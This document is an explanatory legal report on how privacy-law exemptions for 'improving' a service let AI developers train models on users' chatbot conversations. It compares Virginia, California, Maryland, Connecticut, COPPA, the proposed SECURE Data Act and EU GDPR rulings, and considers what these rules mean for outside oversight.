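# Exemptions for using data to improve a service or train a model, and their effect on oversight of AI developers

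## What is a training-improvement exemption?

A training-improvement exemption is a rule in a statute or contract that lets a firm use data to develop or improve a product or model despite a duty or limit that would otherwise apply. Some American states have such rules in their privacy statutes. European data protection law has a similar effect through different rules, and most terms of service for online products contain a version. Firms long relied on these exemptions to debug software and study how people used it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now rely on them to train models on what their users write.

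A user might tell a chatbot that they have had headaches and nausea for three weeks, that they fear it may be something serious, and that they can't afford to see a specialist until next month. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) uses this example to show how much more a conversation reveals than a search query. Some months later, the company might add the conversation to the training data for its next model.

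In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default, including health details. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) gave much the same account of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and noted that users can change the settings. Whether the law allows this training depends on a few rules and on how far an exemption overrides them.

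### The rules at stake

Purpose limitation is the rule that a firm may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The user described the symptoms to get advice, so the dispute is over whether training a model is compatible with that purpose. California's version is weaker than the name suggests. In the law firm Greenberg Traurig's copy of the statute, *California Consumer Privacy Act*, it bars incompatible new uses only if the business has not given notice of them.

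Under data minimisation, a firm may process only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Answering a question about headaches, for example, takes a few facts about headaches. But a general model can learn from almost any text, so naming training as the purpose limits a firm very little. King and colleagues expect regulators to find the rule hard to enforce against products that developers build from as much data as possible.

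Consent means that people knowingly agree to a use of their data. Under an opt-out default, the firm trains on a user's data unless the user refuses. Most people never change a default, so a user's failure to opt out is weak evidence of consent. Some users will not even realise they have disclosed anything. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of someone asking for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, from which a system could infer a health problem.

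A right to deletion lets people require a firm to erase their data. This works for stored chats but poorly for trained models, because nobody can readily isolate what one conversation contributed to a model. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, find few or no ways to correct or delete data once they have been used in training.

The law also distinguishes controllers from processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor is a supplier that handles the data on the controller's instructions (California's near-equivalent of a processor is a "service provider"). The company behind a consumer chatbot is a controller. If a clinic buys the same chatbot for its patients, the clinic will normally be the controller and the developer its processor. If the developer then trains its own models on the patients' chats, it starts using the data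 for its own purposes.

### Four legal forms

Lawmakers and firms have written the exemption in four different ways, and a good deal turns on which of them a firm is using.

The bluntest kind of exemption is a statutory carve-out, which removes legal duties. Virginia's is typical. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-582. Limitations*, the obligations in the state's privacy act do not restrict a firm's ability to collect, use or retain data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Both controllers and processors may invoke it. The effect on the user with the headaches could be considerable. Virginia otherwise requires firms to get consent before processing sensitive data such as a medical diagnosis, and on its face the carve-out removes that duty too.

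A controller that relies on the exemption must keep the processing reasonably necessary and proportionate to the listed purpose, take reasonable steps to protect the data, and bear the burden of showing that it qualifies. That burden helps people who challenge the processing, but they have to know about it first. None of these conditions gives the user a say in the processing.

California's legislators instead listed permitted business purposes, which a business or a service provider working on its behalf may invoke. One version of the list, in a bill on the legislation database LegiScan, includes analytic services, "internal research for technological development and demonstration", and work to verify or maintain the quality or safety of a service or device. The rest of the act still applies to these purposes. The business must disclose its purposes and keep its use of the data reasonably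 necessary and proportionate to them, and consumers keep their right to request deletion, subject to exceptions. Section 7002 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CPPA, adds detail on the restrictions on collecting and using personal information.

European law has no clause that exempts improvement as such. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart prohibit a controller from processing personal data unless it has one of six legal bases. The most relevant here is legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) describes this basis as the one that gives firms the most latitude, and consent as the strictest.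 A firm that relies on legitimate interests must still tell people what it collects, give them access to it and let them object.

A firm can also fail a balancing test. King and colleagues found that every developer whose policies mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interests. They also cite the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that European regulators acted against because people's rights outweighed its interest in collecting images of their faces without consent. A chat about an illness raises a further obstacle because the GDPR treats health data as a special category and forbids processing it unless a separate exception applies.

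The fourth form is a contractual licence, or improvement clause, in a firm's terms of service or privacy policy that permits the use of data to develop or improve services. Any firm can write one and set its own conditions. In a notice in its Nova chatbot, quoted by King and colleagues, Amazon reserves the right to use interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". The social network X went further in January 2026, when, according to Christakis, it widened its definition of user "content" to include prompts and outputs and attached a broad licence to reuse them.

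A licence of this kind generally cannot waive duties that a privacy statute imposes. It binds only the people who accepted it, so a user who mentions a spouse's diagnosis cannot license the spouse's data.

The forms also support one another. California's purpose limitation rule compares each new use with the purpose the business disclosed, so a broader clause in the privacy policy makes a later use easier to defend as compatible. King and colleagues identify one of the developers' strategies as writing notices general enough to cover almost anything a person might do with the product.

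### How much "improve" can cover

All four forms depend on the same word, or a similar one, that can describe very different activities. The table lists its possible meanings from narrowest to widest and applies each to the chat about headaches.

| Meaning of "improve" | What the company does with the chat |
|---|---|
| Fixing a fault in the same service | An engineer examines the chat because the app crashed halfway through it, and repairs the bug |
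| Tuning a feature | The company uses this chat and others like it to make the chatbot more careful with medical questions |
| Building a new product | The company uses the chats to develop a separate symptom checker |
| Training a general model sold to others | The chat joins the training data of a model that the company sells to banks, law firms and software makers |

A user would probably expect the repair, and benefits from it. The engineer needs only one conversation, for an afternoon. Further down the table, the connection to the original request gets weaker and the firm can plausibly call more data necessary. In the bottom row, the beneficiaries are mostly strangers, and there is no obvious point at which the firm has enough data. A person can consistently accept the top row and object to the bottom one.

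Firms rarely offer that choice. Christakis finds four practices behind the phrase "help improve" in consumer chatbots: training future models, adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training, building classifiers that detect abuse, and general analytics, debugging and feature development. This list sorts uses by technique, while the table sorts them by how far the benefit extends beyond the person who supplied the data, so one technique can fall into several of the table's categories. For example, a classifier trained on chats to recognise threats of violence might protect only the service it came from, or might go into every product the company sells. Providers routinely put all four practices under one label, although they affect privacy differently and may have different legal bases. Christakis proposes separate controls for analytics, safety and training.

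Statutory wording leaves similar room for argument. The Code of Virginia lists identifying and repairing technical errors separately, which suggests that "develop, improve, or repair" must cover more than repair, and "develop" describes work on new products more naturally than work on old ones. A developer would add that "technology" is a very general word. But the exemption covers "internal research", and it is something of a stretch to describe producing a commercial model that way. The list's nearby entries cover product recalls, error correction and internal operations that a consumer would reasonably expect, which are all housekeeping. The narrower reading fits the list as a whole better, though the words alone don't require it.

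The dates also support the narrower reading. Virginia enacted its act in 2021, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. California's original statute passed in 2018, and the copy published by the law firm Cooley lets a business refuse to delete data that it needs to "debug to identify and repair errors that impair existing intended functionality", which is language for people who maintain websites and apps. Improvement ordinarily meant analytics and debugging at the time, and nobody had to decide whether the word also covered training a model on customers' writing to generate text for other people. This history undercuts any suggestion that legislators considered model training and approved it. It does not rule out the broader reading, because old statutes regularly govern new technology and a general word can cover uses that its drafters did not foresee.

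Chats can be used in either of the two broad stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large general corpus, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with examples, ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the developer prefers. A model may retain some of its training text and repeat it word for word, whereas a firm that has used a chat log to fix a bug can delete the log and leave nothing of it in the software. King and Saade report that models are more likely to retain and repeat unusual text and text used late in training. This raises concern about post-training on personal conversations, which are often unusual and would be used late. It does not mean that any given chat will resurface. Developers also train their models to withhold personal information, but researchers have repeatedly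 got around such safeguards.

### What oversight means

Oversight here means the ability of people outside the developer to learn of a use of data, contest it or stop it. The idea appears in the Fair Information Practices, a set of US principles from the early 1970s to which King and Meinhardt trace most modern privacy law. The principles required organisations that kept records to let people find out what information was collected, prevent its use for other purposes and correct it.

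Users can exercise oversight by refusing a use of their data or demanding its deletion. Business customers can use their contracts, which can ban training if the customer has enough bargaining power. Regulators can demand records and bring cases, and courts can hear claims and order a firm to stop or to destroy a model. All of them first need to know how a firm uses data, which is hard to find out. King and colleagues had to consult six documents to piece together the practices of OpenAI alone. King told ABC News in September 2026 that outsiders do not really know what companies remove from chats before training or how they clean them. King and Saade write that chatbot developers face "little to no oversight" in how they handle the personal data users type in.

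King contributed to all three of those assessments, so they are closer to one informed opinion than to three independent findings. They also rest mainly on what companies publish. A company may be more careful in private than its policies require, but outsiders have no good way to check. Even users who read the policies and opt out may not prevent their data from being used. Christakis found that in ChatGPT and in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override the opt-out for that conversation.

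## What do US privacy statutes let firms do to improve a product?

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, so what a firm may do with a chat about headaches depends mostly on where the user lives. Virginia's act follows the pattern that most states have adopted, and most of those states' statutes include a similarly worded exemption for internal research. California's statute is structured differently, and Maryland's has a stricter data minimisation rule. A federal rule protects children under 13 in every state.

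### Virginia's carve-out, word by word

As of November 2025, an exemption in the Code of Virginia let firms "collect, use, or retain data" for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists Virginia among the states with recent amendments.

The exemption depends on what a firm does with data as much as on its purpose. "Collect" covers gathering new data as well as reusing old data, and "retain" lets a firm keep data it would otherwise have to delete. The list doesn't include disclosing, sharing or selling, so a firm that passes its users' chats to another company for training can't rely on this clause for the transfer.

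"Internal" describes the research, not the product. A carmaker's crash tests are internal research even though the carmaker sells the cars. A clause about developing products would be nearly useless if firms couldn't release them. So releasing a model does not by itself take the training outside the carve-out. But crash-test records stay in the laboratory, whereas a model may repeat some of its training text to strangers. If that text includes personal data, the firm has disclosed it, and disclosure is not one of the three verbs in the carve-out. The carve-out could therefore cover training a model but not releasing one that repeats somebody's symptoms.

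"Research" is the harder word for developers, and the section does not define it. A Virginia tax regulation, published on the state's online legal database, Virginia LIS, defines it broadly, though a tax definition has no authority over a privacy act. The regulation treats research and development as systematic study aimed at new knowledge and the gradual conversion of that knowledge into a usable product. It excludes changes made merely to meet a customer's specifications. Training a new general model fits this definition fairly well, while adapting an existing model for a single client mostly does not.

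A developer that runs experiments to learn which mixture of data produces the best model is doing research in the ordinary sense of the word. The final training run, which produces the model the firm sells, looks more like manufacturing, but the distinction is unclear because developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Adding each month's chats to an established training routine is less like research than either the experiments or the final run.

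Another exemption in the same section supports a narrow reading of "internal research". Virginia also exempts public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest, but only if an institutional review board or a similar independent body approves and monitors it. That body must consider whether the expected benefits outweigh the privacy risks. Internal research needs no such approval. If the term includes training a commercial model on millions of conversations, Virginia requires outside review for a published scientific study but not for the commercial project. Legislators probably did not intend this. A developer could answer that published research needs more checks because it is shared outside the firm, but this argument is weaker if the firm is about to release its model.

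The last words of the clause, "products, services, or technology", help developers more, because they don't include "its" or mention the product the consumer used. Once something counts as internal research, nothing in the wording stops the firm from using the chat about headaches to develop an unrelated product.

In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) is much more confident that almost identical wording in a federal bill would exempt any data a firm processes for AI training. Null directs privacy work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and was warning Congress against the bill, so he had reason to read the exemption broadly. Developers have the opposite interest, but they also have a motive to read it that way. Neither Null nor developers can cite a ruling for this reading, and the word "research" remains a real obstacle to it.

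A firm that doesn't qualify for the research exemption can try others. Virginia also exempts internal operations that match a consumer's reasonable expectations, and processing needed to provide a requested product or perform a contract with the consumer. Null expects companies to claim that almost everything they do answers a consumer's request or falls under a contract, which may include the privacy policy. Both claims are weak for model training. The chatbot could answer the question about headaches without later training on it, and the firm wants permission to train but has no contractual duty to the user to do so.

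### What the firm must show, and which duties it escapes

Virginia applies the necessity and proportionality tests and the burden of proof, and also requires that the data be adequate, relevant and limited to what the research needs. The firm must consider the nature and purpose of the collection, use or retention as well.

It is uncertain how much "proportionate" adds. In *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Kim doubts that the same word in Connecticut's act does much more than limit collection to what is adequate and relevant. An enforcer could still use the word to ask whether the developer would have achieved the same improvement with the health details removed, or with chats from people who had volunteered them. A firm with the burden of proof needs an answer, preferably from its own experiments. It would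 probably reply that the test applies to the dataset as a whole and not to each message, and the statute's text leaves that open.

A firm also may not use data it processes under the section for purposes outside the section's list, unless the rest of the act allows it. For example, a firm that keeps a chat for research can't rely on the research exemption to target advertisements with it.

The table shows how the carve-out affects the main duties under Virginia's law, based on a literal reading and the assumption that the training qualifies as internal research.

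| Duty in Virginia's act | Effect of the carve-out |
|---|---|
| Collect only what the disclosed purposes require | Gives way to the carve-out's own necessity test |
| Get consent before using data for an incompatible purpose | Falls away |
| Get consent before processing sensitive data | Falls away |
| Delete data on request | Falls away so far as the research needs the data |
| Let people opt out of sales and targeted advertising | Stays, since neither is internal research |
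| Publish a privacy notice | Probably stays, since a notice does not restrict the use of data |
| Keep data reasonably secure | Stays, because the carve-out repeats it |

For ordinary data, the exemption matters less than it appears to from the table, because the duties it removes are weak. Virginia's act measures necessity and compatibility against the purposes the firm itself disclosed, so a firm whose privacy notice mentioned model training when the user signed up may not need the exemption. The act also doesn't give people a right to opt out of training as such.

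The carve-out matters most where disclosure alone would not let the firm use the data. Examples are data that a user has asked the firm to delete, data that the firm collected before its notice mentioned training, and sensitive data, which would otherwise require consent. The headache chat is sensitive data if it reveals a diagnosis, so the people with the most private conversations lose the most protection.

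### California's business purposes and deletion exceptions

Section 1798.140(e) of California's Civil Code lists eight business purposes. The list defines a term used in other provisions, such as the rules on what suppliers may do, and does not itself create exemptions. Two of the purposes concern improvement. The seventh is internal research for technological development and demonstration. The eighth is checking the quality or safety of a service or device that the business owns, makes or controls, and improving, upgrading or enhancing it.

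Under section 1798.121, consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but the business may still use it for some of the listed purposes, including the eighth but not the seventh. So a user can stop a company from using health information for general technological research, but can't stop it from using the information to improve the service it already runs. Training the next general model could fall under either entry, and developers have an obvious reason to call it an upgrade to the existing service. They may not need to, because the right does not cover sensitive information that a business collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person. A developer would say that it trains on chats to improve the model, not to learn about the user.

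California gives businesses less room to refuse deletion requests. Section 1798.105(d) lists the permitted grounds for refusal, and internal product research is not among them. The research ground covers only public or peer-reviewed work and requires the consumer's informed consent. Apart from debugging, the nearest ground is for "solely internal uses" that are reasonably aligned with the consumer's expectations and compatible with the context in which the consumer provided the information. The word "solely" makes releasing a model a bigger problem than it is in Virginia, because "internal" here describes the use of the data rather than the research. If a user asks a company to delete a chat about a headache, the company has to argue that the user would have expected it to keep the chat for training.

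A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, adds that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. A deletion request might therefore apply to a trained model as well as the stored chat. The amendment does not specify how a firm would carry out such a request.

Section 7002 of the state's privacy regulations requires a business to get consent for any use of personal information unless the purpose is consistent with what consumers reasonably expect or compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. The factors for judging consumers' expectations include their relationship with the business, the type of information and how clear and prominent the disclosures were. Being on the list of business purposes counts in favour of a use's compatibility but does not guarantee it.

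The regulation's example of a strong link is between providing a service that a consumer requested and repairing errors in that service. Its example of a weak link is between storing someone's files in the cloud and developing an unrelated facial recognition service. Training the next version of the same chatbot falls between the two, and a developer would stress that its new model is the successor to the service the user chose. A general model that the firm sells to banks is closer to the facial recognition case. How the firm disclosed this use of data to the user also matters, so a vague sentence deep in a privacy policy should help a firm less in California than in Virginia.

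### Stricter minimisation in Maryland

Maryland lets a firm collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested, according to *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026), given to Congress on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. This test does not depend on what the firm says in its own notice. For sensitive data, the standard rises to "strictly necessary".

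A firm can't meet that test by writing a broader privacy policy. It could argue that it has to retrain a chatbot to "maintain" it, because a model becomes outdated without updates. That argument is reasonable for ordinary data but weak for sensitive data, because the service can stay current without using a particular person's symptoms.

But a strict rule only helps if the statute's exceptions don't override it. If a statute combined Maryland's standard with Virginia's exception for internal research, a firm could use data for that research even where the standard would otherwise forbid it. A legislature that copies the standard into a Virginia-style act therefore has to rewrite the exceptions too, and any assessment of Maryland's own rule has to include its exceptions.

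Few states have tried to adopt rules like Maryland's. Kim reports that Connecticut, Colorado and Oregon considered such rules in 2025 but did not adopt them. Connecticut's attorney general had asked for the change.

Techdirt's *The American Privacy Rights Act's Hidden AI Ban* makes a serious argument against such rules. It argues that the strict purpose limits in a 2024 federal bill would outlaw training multipurpose generative models, because these models are meant to handle requests that nobody specified in advance. It also predicts that single-purpose models would be less safe and reliable. The objection is strongest against a rule that forbids reuse even when the user agrees, as the article claims the bill would. It is much weaker against a rule that lets willing users contribute their chats, because a developer might get less data but would not have to build a separate model for every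 purpose.

### Connecticut's disclosure duty

Connecticut legislators kept the link to disclosed purposes but required firms to disclose more. Under a 2025 amendment, in force since July 1, 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 743jj* requires a privacy notice to state whether the firm "collects, uses or sells personal data for the purpose of training large language models". The duty also applies to firms that don't develop AI, such as a shop or a forum that sells its customers' data for training. The law firm BCLP's *Connecticut quietly adds AI disclosure mandate to consumer privacy law* describes the duty as broadly applicable to companies that operate nationally.

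A firm can meet the disclosure duty with one sentence saying whether it trains models on personal data. It does not have to say which data it uses, which models it trains or how a user might refuse, and the duty does not give users a right to refuse. The statement still helps enforcers, because a specific false denial is easier to prove than a misleading hint about "improving services". A carve-out like Virginia's would probably not remove the duty, since disclosing a use does not restrict it.

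The same amendment tightened purpose limitation. A firm needs consent for a "material new purpose", meaning one that is neither reasonably necessary to the disclosed purposes nor compatible with them. To decide whether a purpose qualifies, the firm must consider what the consumer reasonably expected at the time of collection, how the new purpose relates to the old ones and how the new processing might affect the consumer. It must also consider the context and any added safeguards, such as encryption. Kim traces these factors to Colorado's rules and California's section 7002, and through them to the GDPR.

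For the headache chat, the consent rule for sensitive data matters more. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) stresses that accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. In Connecticut, the firm therefore can't rely on an improvement clause in its terms of service to train on health data. It needs a specific opt-in or an exception.

Connecticut's original 2022 act included an exception for internal research much like Virginia's. In 2025 the legislature added another, which Kim describes as covering internal work to detect or correct bias that may result from profiling, subject to safeguards and limits on reuse. The new exception would have been largely unnecessary if "internal research" already covered all work on AI systems. This is only modest evidence for reading "internal research" narrowly, because legislatures often add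 provisions just to remove doubt.

### Rulings on the carve-out

Whether the exemption for internal research covers model training appears to be unsettled. The Connecticut attorney general's report, one place where an official view might have appeared, does not discuss the question. It says that existing privacy law applies to chatbot providers, reports a continuing investigation of one provider over alleged harm to minors, and lists the new disclosure duty.

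Courts have had few chances to rule on what these acts mean. In Virginia and Connecticut, only the attorney general can sue under the privacy act, so a user who objects to training can't sue under it. The Connecticut office also settles cases, which leaves no judicial opinion about what the statute means. Its first settlement under the act came in 2025, two years after the law took effect, when the ticket seller TicketNetwork paid $85,000 over an unreadable privacy notice and data-rights tools that did not work.

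Of the almost 70 complaints the office received under the act, 22 involved organisations or data that might be exempt on various grounds. Until an enforcer challenges a developer, each firm in effect decides for itself what the product-improvement exemption allows.

### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a federal law, so a state exemption can't override it. It applies to online services that are directed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These services must generally get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting a child's personal information.

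The COPPA rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces, has its own exception for "support for the internal operations" of a service. The exception lets a service collect a persistent identifier, such as a cookie or device number, without a parent's consent if the service collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only for listed tasks. These include analysing how the service functions, personalising content and protecting security, but not general product research. A child's messages to a chatbot can contain far more than an identifier, so the exception does little to help a developer train on them.

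In 2025 the FTC amended its children's privacy rule to require separate parental consent before a service discloses a child's personal information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The agency wrote in its explanation of the amendment that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral. A parent can therefore let a child use an app but refuse to let the app's owner send the child's data to an AI developer.

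The FTC's statement is about disclosure to others. When the company that runs a chatbot trains its own model on a child's messages, it has the ordinary duties to describe the use to parents, obtain consent and keep the information only as long as reasonably needed for the purpose it was collected for. It is less clear whether the parent must be able to refuse training separately in that case, which is odd because the largest chatbot companies train their own models.

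COPPA also covers only children under 13. According to Kim, Connecticut's amended act bars firms from processing the data of anyone under 18 unless this is reasonably necessary to provide the online service. The minor's consent no longer overrides that limit. Training a general model on a teenager's chats would be hard to defend under such a rule, unless one of the act's exceptions applied.

### The SECURE Data Act

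A federal bill introduced in April 2026 would extend the exemption nationwide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, would not restrict a firm's ability to collect, use or retain personal data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". FPF's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* lists this among the bill's exceptions for common business activities.

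The bill's version is weaker than Virginia's. Its section on exceptions copies the purpose almost word for word but leaves out the conditions that follow it in Virginia's law. It does not require the research use to be necessary and proportionate, and does not place the burden of proof on the firm. The bill has a general minimisation rule, but that rule depends on the purposes the firm discloses, and the exception also overrides it.

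A provision on deletion would widen the effect. A firm that obtained personal data from someone other than the consumer could satisfy a deletion request by no longer processing the data for any purpose "other than a purpose that is exempt". Internal research would presumably be exempt, so a developer that had bought a dataset that included someone's personal data could keep using that data for research after the person asked for its deletion.

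Enforcers would also have to notify a firm in writing and wait at least 45 days before bringing a case. A firm that cured the violation in that time would not have broken the law. This works well enough for a missing link in a privacy notice. It is unclear how a firm would cure a violation that involved training a model on chats, because deleting the chats does not change the trained model.

The bill would matter most in states that now have stronger rules. Null warns that it would override any state law that "relates to the provisions of" the act, and Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, also describes its preemption of state law as broad. California's test of consumer expectations, Maryland's minimisation standard and Connecticut's statement on language models could all be overridden.

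Supporters of the bill want one national standard. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) covers a House hearing whose witnesses included a representative of BSA, a software industry group. BSA argued that the bill's core structure already has bipartisan support because 10 Democratic and 11 Republican governors have signed laws built on it. Those laws are good evidence that the structure is politically acceptable, but they do not show that either party supports using the research exception to train models.

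LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) records no formal action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan expects it to keep influencing the debate, and its sponsors or their successors could reintroduce the same wording.

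## When do EU and UK law accept improvement as a reason to train?

The GDPR has no exemption like Virginia's. A company that wants to train on the headache chat in Europe needs a legal basis for the training, and improving a product is not one. It must also comply with purpose limitation and qualify for an exception to the ban on processing health data, and meeting one of these requirements does not satisfy the others.

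Explicit consent would satisfy both the rules on legal basis and those on sensitive data. Developers rarely ask for it because an opt-out default brings in much more data. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so largely the same rules apply there. Changes made in 2025 affect this topic mostly where research is concerned.

### Contract

The GDPR lets a firm process a person's data when this is necessary to perform a contract with that person. A chatbot's terms of service are a contract with the user, so a firm whose terms promise a constantly improving service might argue that training is necessary to perform it.

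The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected most versions of this argument in its Guidelines 2/2019. The Board asks whether the firm could deliver the service without the processing, whatever the terms say. It accepts that terms routinely mention improvements, but reasons that people usually sign up for a service as it exists, so the contract does not generally require the firm to use their data to improve the service or add functions. An exception might be an assistant that someone pays for because it learns their own writing style, since the learning is then the service. That reasoning would not extend to training a model for everybody else.

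In January 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €5.5 million for relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for using their data to improve the service and keep it secure. The case began with a complaint on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, after WhatsApp required users to accept new terms to keep using the app. The Commission's draft decision had accepted contract as a legal basis, but regulators in other countries objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board ordered the Commission to reverse its finding.

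The fine was trivial for a company of that size. The case concerned a messaging app, but its reasoning extends easily to chatbots, which can answer a question without training on it. The EU's Court of Justice set a similarly strict test in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). It held that a firm can rely on contract as a legal basis for processing data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract.

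Users have a right to object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, but not to processing that rests on contract. When regulators ruled out contract as a legal basis, they pushed firms towards one that gives users more control.

### The three-step test for legitimate interests

The test has three steps: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. Improvement usually passes the first step. In 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors, the Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is lawful. Most disputes are therefore about the second and third steps.

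The Court considered "product improvement" in C-252/21. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had forbidden Meta to combine people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps without their consent. Meta offered product improvement as one of several justifications. The Court did not rule out that a firm's interest in making its product more efficient and attractive could justify processing personal data. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights in Meta's case, because the processing was extensive, affected users significantly and went beyond what they could reasonably expect. It left the final assessment to the German court.

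The Board addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest. But a firm must describe its interest clearly and precisely, which "to improve our services" does not do. The firm must also consider whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data or none.

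For the balancing step, the Board considers whether people could reasonably expect the training. Relevant facts include whether the data were public, the person's relationship with the firm, and the privacy settings the service offers. A firm can't create the expectation just by adding a sentence to its privacy policy. That makes the European test harder to satisfy by drafting than American statutes that judge a use against the firm's own disclosures. A firm can strengthen its case with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties, such as removing identifiers or giving people time before training starts to opt out without stating a reason.

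The Board also considered models that a developer had trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the earlier breach may count against later uses, and another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant.

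Five months later, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, applied the opinion to Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the court to stop the plan, and on May 23, 2025 the court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that training needs large amounts of data which nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and that no milder method would work as well.

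In the balancing step, the court relied heavily on Meta's safeguards. The posts were already public and open to search engines. Meta had told users about the plan, removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let people object or make their posts private. The court accepted that the data would include some posts about children and sensitive information, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed.

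### Where the authorities disagree

| Authority | Data at issue | Position | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines 2/2019 | Data from online services | Contract does not generally cover improvement | Guidance |
| WhatsApp decision | Use of a messaging app | Contract does not cover service improvement | Binds WhatsApp |
| C-252/21 | Activity on other sites and services, linked to Facebook accounts | Improvement can be a legitimate interest, but probably loses the balance here | Binding interpretation of EU law |
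| Opinion 28/2024 | Personal data used in AI models | Legitimate interests may work, case by case | Not binding |
| Cologne ruling | Public posts by adults | Legitimate interests prevail | Urgent ruling by one national court |

C-252/21 and the Cologne ruling differ partly because their facts differ. In C-252/21, Meta tracked people across the internet and linked the data to their accounts. In the Cologne case, it planned to train on posts that people had published and did not aim to build profiles of them. A court could therefore forbid the tracking and permit the training without contradicting itself.

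The conflict is harder to explain away for sensitive data. The Court of Justice held in C-252/21 that if a firm collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. On that reading, the ban would cover almost any large training set. The Cologne court avoided this result in two ways. For people who had posted publicly about themselves, it used the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. For other people mentioned in posts, it held that the ban takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove the data, an approach it borrowed from cases about search engines. It is doubtful that this approach suits AI training, because a developer can't readily remove one person's data from a trained model the way a search engine can remove a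 link.

The headache chat falls between the two cases. The user gave it directly to the company that wants to train on it, so the training is easier to expect than tracking on somebody else's website. But the user did not publish it, so the company cannot rely on the fact that helped Meta most in Cologne or on the exception for data made public. A chatbot developer that copied Meta's notices and opt-out would have a plausible case for training on ordinary chats. Legitimate interests would not be enough for chats about illness, which also require an exception.

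Opinion 28/2024 does not resolve this, because the Board left sensitive data outside its scope. Developers also cannot easily get a court to settle what the opinion means. Barczentewicz (2026) notes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to a different Board opinion because such opinions are not legally binding. Meta's appeal was pending in June. Barczentewicz writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that wants lighter data regulation, but his complaint that regulators rely on these opinions in practice while courts generally will not review them is fair.

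### Compatible use and scientific research

A firm with a legal basis still has to respect purpose limitation. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists the factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one: the link between them, the context in which the firm collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. If the firm originally relied on consent, it generally can't use this test and has to ask again.

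The Court of Justice applied the test to fixing errors in a 2022 case (C-77/21). After a server fault, the Hungarian internet provider Digi had copied customer data into a test database. The Court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because customers' contracts depended on a working service. But Digi broke a separate rule by keeping the database after it had finished the tests. The judgment supports reusing data to "improve" a service in the narrowest sense, fixing faults, with a duty to delete the data afterwards. It gives much less support for training a general model, which is less closely linked to the customer's contract and has no obvious end.

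The GDPR presumes that further processing for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided the firm applies suitable safeguards. Its preamble states that research should be interpreted broadly, including privately funded research and "technological development and demonstration", which is nearly the same wording as in California's list of business purposes. A developer could therefore describe training as research and avoid the compatibility test, although it would still need a legal basis.

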